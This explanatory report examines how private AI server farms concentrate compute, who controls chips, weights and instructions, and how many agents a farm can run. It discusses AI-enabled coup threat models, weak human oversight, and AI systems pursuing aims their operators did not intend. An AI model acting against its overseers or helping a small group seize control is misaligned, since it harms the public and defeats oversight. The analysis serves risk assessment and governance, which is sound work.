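# Large AI systems on private server farms: the risks of unregulated computing power and weak human oversight

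## What a private server farm is, and the three conditions that make it a risk

A server farm, more often called a data centre in the industry, is a building or linked set of buildings full of computers that one organisation runs as a single facility. Many server farms handle ordinary internet services such as websites, email and file storage. Since the early 2020s, technology companies have also built them for artificial intelligence (AI), and the largest of these can now draw more than a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a nuclear reactor.

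A server farm is private when a company owns it, rather than a government or a university. The worry is that a company, or several companies that pool their hardware, could run enough copies of a very capable AI system to do work that once took thousands of willing employees. If no rule covers that computing power, and few people check what the system does, a handful of people could use it to do enormous harm. The system could also do enormous harm itself if it came to act against the wishes of the people who run it.

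### Chips, weights and copies

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies AI chips by features including circuits dedicated to that multiplication, support for short number formats that trade precision for speed, and very fast memory. The best-known example is the H100, made by the American firm Nvidia.

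Computing power, or compute, can be measured in chips, arithmetic operations (FLOP), or the electrical power that the machines can draw. Because chips differ so much, researchers often convert them into "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of AI facilities from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* divides the highest rate at which a site's chips can perform 8-bit operations by the rate of a single H100, roughly 2,000 trillion a second. The result is a theoretical peak, and real work runs slower.

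A server farm uses its chips for two jobs, training and inference. In training, a program passes vast amounts of text and other data through a model and gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the output improves. The finished model consists of these weights, which are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a customer or carry out a task. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for inference.

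Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, while running a single copy takes only a small group of them. A company that has finished training can therefore use the same chips for inference and run a great many copies at once. Hardware that works for inference is not always suitable for training, however. Colossus 1, a Memphis farm owned by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), mixes several generations of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reported that this mixture made the farm unsuitable for training the company's Grok models, and that Anthropic, a rival developer, uses it for inference instead.

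Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run it, but both are necessary. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic guard the weights of their best models. Others release open-weight models, which Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, describe as "published free for anyone to download and use", so only the chips needed to run them are scarce.

A running copy can act as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment to take many steps towards a goal that someone has set. Agents can work at the same time, send each other messages and run overnight. Because they share one set of weights, they all have the same skills and flaws.

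### Who holds what

An AI server farm has at least six layers, and a different party may hold each, so the farm may not have a single owner.

| Layer | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Site and power supply | Cut off the electricity; measure how much the farm draws |
| Building | Decide who enters; run the cooling; end the lease |
| Chips | Choose who may use them; disconnect machines |
| Software that assigns work | Start, stop and move jobs; see which account is running them |
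| Weights | Run, copy, alter or delete the model |
| Instructions | Set the goals and permissions under which each copy works |

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows how widely the ownership and operation of a data centre can be divided. It is the first site in a $500 billion building programme involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The developer Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, according to *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025). Crusoe built eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, according to the data centre directory Baxtel. Crusoe also applied to build a 360-megawatt gas power plant there and received its permit six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Oracle owns the chips,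 which early reports said cost about $40 billion. In *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, Siegler tried to write out the chain of lenders, builders, suppliers and users. He listed seven names and ended with an arrow and an ellipsis, suggesting that there were more.

The operator is the organization that runs the farm day to day, and it need not own the building, the chips or the model. A rental provider, known in the industry as a "neocloud", buys AI chips and rents out access to them. A special-purpose company exists only to hold one project's assets and debts, and several firms may own it together.

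Those who control the lower layers, such as a landlord or a power company, can stop everything on the site but may know little about what the AI is doing. Whoever holds the weights and writes the instructions decides what it does. The company that owns the chips and the company that runs the AI on them can be competitors. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), Anthropic has had the use of all of Colossus 1 since May 2026, but the chips still belong to SpaceXAI. Google, by contrast, has both its own chips and its own AI laboratory, though it also rents some of its capacity to outside customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds more AI compute than any other company, most of it in chips Google designed.

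### How large the farms are, and whose

By the end of November 2026, the five largest AI farms Epoch AI had identified were all in the United States. The table combines Epoch AI's size estimates with its record of who uses each site. "IT power" is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone, without cooling.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
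| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

I would not put much weight on the exact order.

 

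Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from early November, still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. It states that only about 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The order of magnitude for Colossus 2 is more certain, and it is similar to San Diego's average draw of about 800 megawatts.

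These sites have grown fast. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer, Summit, at a US government laboratory, needed 13 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for electrical power every ten months. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028 if the company keeps to its plans.

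Ownership shifted towards companies over the same period. Pilz and colleagues found that companies held less than 40 per cent of the total performance in their dataset in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15. These percentages are rough because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The true private share is probably higher, since companies publish less about their machines than governments do.

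More recently, Epoch AI used a different method, tracking chip purchases, and reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The total private share would be at least that high, since the estimate covers only five companies. Computing power is also concentrated geographically. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *The Compute Coalition* that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to hold less computing power than New Carlisle.

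The owner of a large farm of AI chips does not necessarily use it for the most advanced AI, and may well be running a system that recommends videos. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 give OpenAI the use of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, or about 6.1 million in total. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts the world total at the time at about 20 million, so the five leading developers used roughly 30% of it.

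The list of known sites is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of global AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent, and that farms below 100 megawatts are the easiest to miss.

### Where the worry came from

Most of this debate uses the image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he summed up with this phrase his observation that the chips that train a model can later run millions of copies of it, each working faster than a person. The essay was mainly about the good these copies might do.

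In April 2025 the research organisation Forethought borrowed the phrase for *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a state. The study argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, and that AI that replaces those people removes this check. It states that this would require AI far more advanced than the systems available in 2025.

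In January 2026, Amodei returned to the image in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay asks the reader to play national security adviser to a major state on the day that 50 million such geniuses appear, with motives anywhere between complete obedience and something alien. The geniuses would be dangerous in the wrong hands if they were obedient, and in anyone's hands if their motives were alien. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei also named his own industry as a source of risk, in part because AI companies control large data centres.

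Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and his co-author Nathan Sanders are skeptical of such warnings. They argue that AI companies profit from the idea that their products are dangerously powerful, and that the real threat is corporate wealth and its hold on politics. They add that demand for centralised computing may fall as models shrink enough to run on people's own devices. Their point about motive is fair, though a self-interested warning can still be correct. If models shrink so that a capable one needs fewer chips, small farms matter more, but a large farm can also run more copies.

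### The three conditions

The claim under study is that danger arises when a large AI system, compute that no rule covers and weak human oversight occur together.

A large AI system, in this sense, means a capable model running in many copies. Capability and number both count.

The "no rule covers" condition concerns rules about what the chips compute and for whom, which the laws of late 2026 provide only in part. Plenty of other rules apply to any big building. Colossus 1 has drawn lawsuits and a congressional probe, but *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center* (Wittenberg, 2026) describes disputes over clean-air requirements and the reuse of water. Rules of that sort don't govern what the chips compute or for whom.

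Human oversight means that people can see what an AI system does, understand it, and stop it in time. Outsiders have more difficulty judging this oversight when a company keeps a model for internal use, without releasing it to customers, because no outside users can notice odd behaviour.

Removing the conditions one at a time shows what each adds to the risk. The first case is a server farm with no large AI system, such as a bank's ordinary data centre. It may hold thousands of servers that only a few employees understand, and rules on AI compute may not cover it. A failure there could do serious harm by stopping payments or exposing customers' savings. But the servers carry out procedures that programmers wrote, and they cannot devise a plan or persuade an official to do something.

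It is less clear whether a weak model on an unregulated farm is a risk. A million copies of a system that can write only clumsy advertisements could flood the internet with spam, but adding another million would not make any of them a competent engineer. However, the operator could remove this limit in an afternoon by loading better weights, perhaps from a free download, and the change would not be visible from the air.

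A public supercomputer could run a powerful model under inspection. The law would limit who may use it, and inspectors could read its records and halt a job. Accidents and abuse by the state would still be possible, and Forethought counts heads of state and military officials among the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup. Inspection lowers the risk here more than public ownership does. The example is somewhat idealised, because the most expensive government machines that Pilz and colleagues list cost about $600 million each, compared with $7 billion for Colossus 1 in early 2025.

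The last two conditions are harder to separate. A company can oversee its AI well without being legally required to, but that oversight lasts only as long as its managers want it. A company can also file every document the law demands while nobody on its staff understands what the agents are doing. Rules make oversight difficult to abandon, but they are effective only when the people doing it are competent.

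A catastrophe requires more than these three conditions. Someone must also want to misuse the system, or the system must pursue aims its operators did not intend. In either case, its work must reach the world outside the building through networks, money, machines or people.

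## How much work an AI system on one server farm can do

The size of an AI system is a matter of how much it can get done, and counting chips is only a first step towards that. The amount depends on how skilled one copy is, how many copies run at once, how fast each of them works, and for how many hours. The last three quantities multiply:

*hours of human work per year = copies × speed relative to a person × hours each copy runs*

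A copy of an AI system that works at a person's pace without stopping works 8,760 hours a year. Forethought compares this with about 1,800 hours for the average American worker, so one copy works nearly as many hours as five employees.

Skill determines which tasks the copies can do, and adding more copies does not make up for a lack of skill. A large AI system is therefore one whose copies can together do the skilled work of thousands of people, counting only the tasks they finish to a usable standard.

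### Counting the agents

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If we know how many tokens a chip can produce each second, and how many each agent uses, we can estimate how many agents a farm can run:

*agents at once = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent*

The research firm SemiAnalysis runs open-weight models on real hardware and publishes their speeds. In February 2026 it tested DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, on H100 chips. Its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports an output of 116 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 30 tokens per second.

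SemiAnalysis prices the result per million "total tokens", so the 116 tokens a second evidently include the text that the model reads as well as the text it writes. The test supplied about 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, so the model writes only a ninth of the 116, or about 13 tokens a second. Dividing 13 by 30 gives 0.43 agents per chip, or about three agents for every seven chips. Dividing the full 116 by 30 would overstate the number at almost four agents per chip.

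The same mistake is even larger with figures from agent work. An agent processes its whole history at every step, so the server keeps earlier calculations in memory to avoid repeating them. Benchmarks often count these reused tokens as newly processed. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B — H100 vs H200* lists 6,053 tokens per second per H100 at 86 per user, which would suggest 70 agents on each chip, but it shows only about 12 sessions running at once. If they shared a standard server of eight chips, that is 1.5 per chip.

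The table uses the figure of 0.43. The smallest farm has 750 H100s, roughly the equivalent of a threshold in US export rules.

| H100 chips | Agents at once | If one input is ten times worse | If one input is ten times better | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 320 | 32 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 10,000 | 4,300 | 430 | 43,000 | 21,000 |
| 100,000 | 43,000 | 4,300 | 430,000 | 210,000 |

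The two middle columns apply whichever input changes. Ten times as many chips, ten times as many tokens per chip, or agents that run at a tenth of the speed would each multiply the count by ten. If two inputs are each off by a factor of ten and both errors push the count the same way, the count is off by a factor of a hundred. The last column assumes that an agent works at a person's pace, and it does not account for the quality of the work.

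An AI system on even the smallest of these farms could work as many hours as the staff of a sizeable company. 750 H100s cost about $10 million a year at $1.55 per chip-hour, the figure SemiAnalysis uses for specialist rental providers.

In practice, the inputs depend on each other. A chip processes requests from many agents in a batch, and a bigger batch produces more tokens in total but slows each agent. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a chip's throughput from about 5,900 to 200. At the higher speed, the chip could run only about 1/300 as many agents, and together they would do about a thirtieth of the work. To get the most work from a farm, it makes sense to run many slow agents and use fewer, faster ones only when a deadline matters.

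Tokens per chip is the least certain input, and most of the uncertainty is on the high side. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens per second for the H200 and 74 for the H100 when each user receives 50 tokens per second, a thirteenfold difference. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that racks of the newer GB300 chip reached up to 100 times the throughput of H100s, although part of that gain came from a shorter number format.

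Counting agents directly is a better check. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a set of chips. The testers double the number of agents until the responses become too slow, then search for the highest number that still meets the speed target. The easiest target for the model they used, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is 20 tokens a second per agent. Wccftech reported 1.4 agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the matching per-megawatt counts as results for that easiest target.

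The H200 result is about three times the estimate of 0.43, which is fairly close given that the H200 has more memory and the agents could run more slowly. At the GB300 rate, 100,000 chips would run 5.75 million agents. The gap between the two chips may be smaller than these results suggest, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that its setup could probably be improved.

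Real agents also spend time waiting. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the simulated agents pause for a median of about a second whenever they use a tool. But an agent that waits an hour for a program to finish hardly uses the chips meanwhile, so a farm could have many more agents in progress than the formula gives.

In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. At 0.43 agents per chip, they would need about 70,000 H100s, or about 6 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated Anthropic could use at the end of 2025. At the GB300 rate, they would need about 520 chips, though that is probably too low because Anthropic's models may be more demanding than DeepSeek's. Either figure is a small part of what the company has, and a firm that used all its chips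 for its own agents could run far more than 30,000.

### The estimate of billions of copies

Forethought reached much larger numbers in its study of AI-enabled coups. It estimated that by 2030 an AI company could probably run "millions or billions of copies" of a system, and its worked example gives one to ten billion. It divided the company's computing power by the amount one copy would need, which it assumed to be equal to that of a human brain.

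Nobody knows how much work an AI system on one server farm can do. Forethought used a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, so the answer can vary by a factor of 10,000 even before accounting for uncertainty about how many chips a company will own.

Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

| Operations per second for one copy | Copies on Colossus 2 |
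|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> (lowest brain estimate) | 295 million |
| 10<sup>15</sup> (middle of the range) | 3 million |
| 10<sup>17</sup> (highest brain estimate) | 30,000 |
| About 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> (DeepSeek R1 at 0.43 agents per H100) | 630,000 |

A billion copies at the middle estimate would take 500 million H100s, about 25 times the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. At the lowest estimate they would take 5 million H100s, which one company could plausibly own by 2030. The claim of billions of copies therefore depends on the low end of the range, very fast growth in chips, or a mix of the two.

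The last row of the table is a partial test of Forethought's assumption. One agent running DeepSeek R1 takes up about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second of a chip's peak capacity, which is already within the range for a brain. An agent can therefore run on that much computing power, but it is doubtful whether such an agent can match an expert, and DeepSeek R1 cannot. Forethought's estimate is for AI that surpasses top human experts with the same number of operations. If a system needed ten times more to reach that level, only a tenth as many copies could run on the same hardware.

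Operation counts are also a crude measure of a chip's capacity for this work. As Patel and colleagues explain, a chip writing text has to fetch the session's stored history from memory for every new token, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Computing power equal to the brain's could therefore support fewer copies than the division suggests.

Better software, however, can increase throughput without any change to the chips. Patel and colleagues found that it almost doubled the throughput of some AMD systems in under two months. But their H200 results on a single server did not improve over four months, because engineers had already brought performance close to the theoretical limit. Large gains from software alone are more likely on new hardware than on the older chips that a small owner can afford.

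The estimate that one server farm could run hundreds of thousands to several million AI agents in late 2026 is well supported. Forecasts of billions of agents are about a different kind of AI and a much larger stock of chips.

### How good the work is

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's skill by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on estimates of how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days.

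This result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about a large workforce than it might seem. METR had too few longer tasks to measure much beyond 16 hours. Its tasks are mostly software problems with a clear test of success, which a manager's work often lacks. A horizon of 16 hours also means that half the attempts at a task of that length fail.

Suppose a project has five stages in a row, each as hard as a 16-hour task, which the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. If nobody corrects mistakes between stages, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 per cent. Now suppose that ten copies attempt a single stage separately and somebody can recognise a good answer. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 per cent. Running many copies can therefore make up for poor reliability, but only when the results are easy to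 check and the copies do not all fail for the same reason. The second condition is hard to meet with copies of one model, because they share the same weaknesses.

An experiment by Anthropic shows how well AI agents can do research when their results are easy to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company gave nine agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. They recovered 97 per cent of a gap in performance over 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week. However, the agents had far more working hours than the researchers, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The agents also had a score to aim at, so they could quickly find out whether an idea helped.

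Work without such a score has gone worse. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that an agent can carry out every technical step of a project and still not produce results an expert would accept.

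The problem also appears in ordinary use, in a milder form. In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a human longer. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that, by OpenAI's measurements, a person had to step in on over half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

So a large workforce of agents still needs a human staff. Suppose that each agent finishes four six-hour tasks a day, that half of these need help from a person, and that each interruption takes ten minutes. The 4,300 agents on a farm of 10,000 H100s would then need about 1,400 hours of human attention a day, or 180 people working eight-hour shifts. That is far fewer than the 21,000 employees whose hours the agents match, but more than a handful of conspirators. If only one task in a hundred needed help, four people could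 provide it.

Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest step sets the limit once the others speed up. If review takes a tenth of a project's time and nobody can shorten it, the project can never go more than ten times faster, however many agents write the code. The Decoder also describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That would require either agents reliable enough to need little review or other AI systems to do the reviewing.

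A farm's agent count is therefore closest to the equivalent number of human workers when a computer can check the work, such as code that must pass a test. It is also a fair guide when failures matter little, as with sending millions of messages in the hope that a few will persuade someone. On a long project that depends on judgement, 43,000 agents could accomplish much less than 43,000 people.

### What an owner who trains nothing can run

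A company that can buy chips but cannot train a leading model would have to use an open-weight model. By the summer of 2026, several strong ones were available, most of them Chinese. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion weights) and Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion). They put Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, and they describe GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, as "frontier level".

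Their benchmark measures speed, but neither speed nor size shows how good a model's work is. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines tests of ability. In September 2026, the leading closed model on the index was Claude Opus 5.5, with a score of 58. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of 45 for GLM 5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3. The owner of a private farm could therefore download a model that is clearly weaker than the best but still capable of serious work.

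A gap of twelve points does not convert precisely into months, but the effect of a lag in months is easier to work out. Anthropic estimates that time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, a model eight months behind the leader would have a quarter of its horizon, so it could handle four-hour tasks when the leader could handle sixteen-hour ones. To compensate, the owner could break a project into shorter pieces. But somebody would then have to divide up the work and fit the results together, which are among the jobs that agents do least reliably.

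The age of the chips also limits which models a farm can run. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a farm needs 35 of them just to hold the model, and a farm of 750 could hold only 21 copies. Quilici and colleagues found that H100-generation chips ran Kimi K3 poorly on agent work, partly because of the model's size and partly because few engineers had adapted the software to older hardware. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion weights, fits on a single server of eight H100s.

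An owner of the newest chips can run the largest open models at full scale without a research laboratory. Quilici and colleagues publish the settings behind their results and the recorded agent sessions they used for testing. A small team of competent engineers could start from those.

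## Pooled hardware and the few people who can direct it

Few companies can pay for 100,000 AI chips alone. Several companies together might manage it, and so might an investment fund, a group of governments or a few hundred volunteers with good graphics cards. Dividing ownership of the hardware this way does not necessarily stop a few people from controlling it. Contributors of hardware or money may have no say in what the system does, and the people who direct it may own none of the chips.

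### Five kinds of control

One person in a small firm may own the chips, hold the passwords and write the instructions, but when hardware is pooled, different people do these things, and it matters which of them can act alone.

The owner of the chips has a legal right to decide who uses them. Owners usually exercise this right slowly, because breaking a contract with a user would cost them money. Access to the weights is harder to take back than access to the chips, since someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere even after losing their job.

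Administrator rights are permissions, in the form of passwords or cryptographic keys, to start and stop jobs, create accounts, and read or delete records. An administrator can use them at any hour without asking anyone, unless the software requires a second person's approval. Writing the model's instructions can be just as quick. In most systems, every copy of the model has a "system prompt", a standing text that it processes before anything a user types, and adding one sentence there can change how every copy behaves.

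A vote on the board is the strongest of these powers in law but gives the least direct control over the machines. Directors appoint and dismiss managers. A director who wants to change what the system does has to tell a manager, who has to tell an engineer, and either of them can refuse or call a journalist. The engineer on the night shift may well be able to change the system without having the authority to do so.

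### Rented chips, joint companies and public pools

A rental provider buys chips with money from lenders and shareholders, and its customers share them. The rocket company SpaceX entered this business by merging with xAI, which gave it ownership of the chips in Colossus 1. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's computing power is worth $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic decides what runs on the chips because it has the model weights and writes the instructions. SpaceX could disconnect the machines, but it has a strong reason not to, because a year's rent is $15 billion, about 80 per cent of its 2025 revenue.

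SpaceX owns the site, so it can measure the electricity and network traffic. Whether it can see more depends on the contract and on how Anthropic has set up the machines. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes contracts as an increasingly important way to divide responsibilities between operators, large cloud companies and tenants, so an outsider who has not read the contract cannot tell who may switch off what. Sometimes it is unclear even who owns the rental provider, as with the Singapore firm Megaspeed.

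A special-purpose company divides the ownership more formally. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital announced a joint company to build Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana, at a cost of about $27 billion. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 per cent of the company and Meta owns 20. The company owns the buildings and the long-lasting power and cooling equipment, and Meta manages the property and rents it back, initially for four years. Meta therefore decides what runs there despite its minority stake. The funds have a landlord's powers, so they can normally act if the tenant breaks the lease. They can check whether the rent arrives, but they cannot learn from that what the AI is doing.

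Governments pool hardware too. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, among the initiatives that open publicly funded machines to many users. EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER, opened in September 2025 at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU and Germany split the cost. Researchers and companies apply for time, expert reviewers rank the applications, and the staff in Jülich run the accepted jobs and can halt them.

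EuroHPC publishes the names of the projects that win computing time, so a taxpayer can find out far more about JUPITER's work than a Blue Owl investor can about Hyperion's. Reviewers from outside the operator must also approve a project before it starts, a check that private pools usually lack. However, the reviewers judge only the application, and staff with administrator rights could still run something else.

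### Training one model over the internet

Contributors can also train a model together while keeping their hardware at home. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such methods, distinguishes this from one large company spreading a training run over several of its own sites. The company's chips may be hundreds of miles apart, but it still controls them centrally.

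Slow connections are the main technical obstacle to training on pooled hardware. In ordinary training, the machines exchange an update about as large as the model after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take about 5,000 years over a typical home connection. Engineers have found two main ways around this problem. Each participant can train a complete copy of the model alone for a while and then send a compressed summary of the changes, or the participants can split the model so that each holds only a part.

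In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with each participant holding a complete copy of the model. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging weight changes that the software had compressed by a factor of more than 146. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 in each round. Anyone could join without an invitation, but the team expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which have far more computing power than a gaming computer.

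This appears to be the largest model that independent contributors have trained over the internet. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article from late July, still treated it as the record. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims to have trained a model with 107 billion weights eight months earlier. But *DiLoCoX* (2025), the paper behind that claim, describes an experiment on 160 chips in which researchers slowed the network to imitate an ordinary connection and trained for 4,000 steps on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The experiment is good evidence for the method, but it did not produce a finished model from a crowd of contributors. In March 2026, 0G Labs announced that it had begun retraining the model in public.

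Covenant-72B is still a small model by the standards of the leading companies. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, gives about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for its whole training run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest models trained over the internet in 2025 used a similar amount, about a thousandth of what Grok 4 used. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6 for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

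The gap could narrow. Epoch AI found that the compute behind these projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for leading models. If both rates continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because the networks would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest of its kind so far. At its peak, it could have done about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4 but not the leading models of 2025. For now, a group that wants a strong model would do better to download one than to train one on pooled hardware.

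### Who directs a network of volunteers

Lidin and colleagues, rather than the people who supplied the chips, chose the data and method for training Covenant-72B. They also changed the settings during the run, extending the schedule when fewer participants turned up than planned and reducing the size of each update when progress slowed near the end. A program called a validator scored every contribution and selected the ones that counted. The team then worked separately from the network on the last stage of training, which turns the model into a chat assistant and determines much of how it behaves.

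A single participant also could do little by leaving. An average of 24.4 participants were active in each round, more than the run used, and the team calibrated the rewards so that someone would quickly replace anyone who left. Participants could, however, see where the others stored their contributions, and each had a complete copy of the model. The team has since published the weights, so anyone who dislikes its decisions can change the model and run their own version.

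In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of which used consumer graphics cards. They split the model into seven stages, and each machine held only one. They write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". The run would have stopped if everyone holding the same stage had left at once.

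One program, the Authorizer, decides which machines may join, checks their software and assigns each to a stage. Machines left the training run 607 times, about 15 times a day, so the network would soon have shrunk if the Authorizer had stopped admitting new ones. Pluralis, the company behind the project, also runs the services that monitor training and save copies of its progress. If those copies cover all seven stages, Pluralis could put the whole model together.

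Some of the same researchers go further in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), which notes that every machine in an earlier volunteer project had a copy of the weights and proposes a way to train and run a model that no participant can extract. Participants could not take the model and misuse it elsewhere, but a contributor who suspected a problem could not take a copy to examine either. Everyone would also depend more on whoever decides which machines can join.

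A few people may also control the network that pooled hardware runs on. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in a currency, TAO, for supplying computing work. Bittensor's *Governance* says that changes to the network's software go through the Triumvirate, a group with three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, and that there is "no on-chain voting today". A Bittensor roadmap last edited in February 2026 says that two of the three keys are enough to approve a change. It calls the project "operationally centralized" and describes full decentralisation as a plan.

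In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the Triumvirate and of punishing Covenant by suspending its payments. TAO lost 15 per cent of its value in two hours. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves said he had no power to suspend payments and had only sold some of his own tokens, as any holder could. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, but did not answer the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

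Both parties to the dispute have money at stake, and it remains unresolved. If Dare is right, one person can change the rules for everyone on the network, and if he is wrong, it takes two people. In either case, the keys are better suited to undermining a project than to directing it, because whoever holds them could change the payment rules until contributors left but could not change a model that people had already downloaded.

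### Twelve firms and three employees

Suppose twelve firms each supply 10,000 H100s to a shared farm. At the earlier estimate of 0.43 agents per chip, the farm can run about 52,000 agents at once. Each firm has one seat on a board that decides by majority, and the firms hire an operator to run the site. Three of the operator's employees have administrator rights and assign the work. The weights are on the farm's storage, and the software accepts commands from any of the three.

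Officially, seven firms vote to give the system a new purpose, and an employee carries out the decision. But any one of the three employees, who own no part of the system, could redirect it alone and without a vote by loading new instructions and starting the agents.

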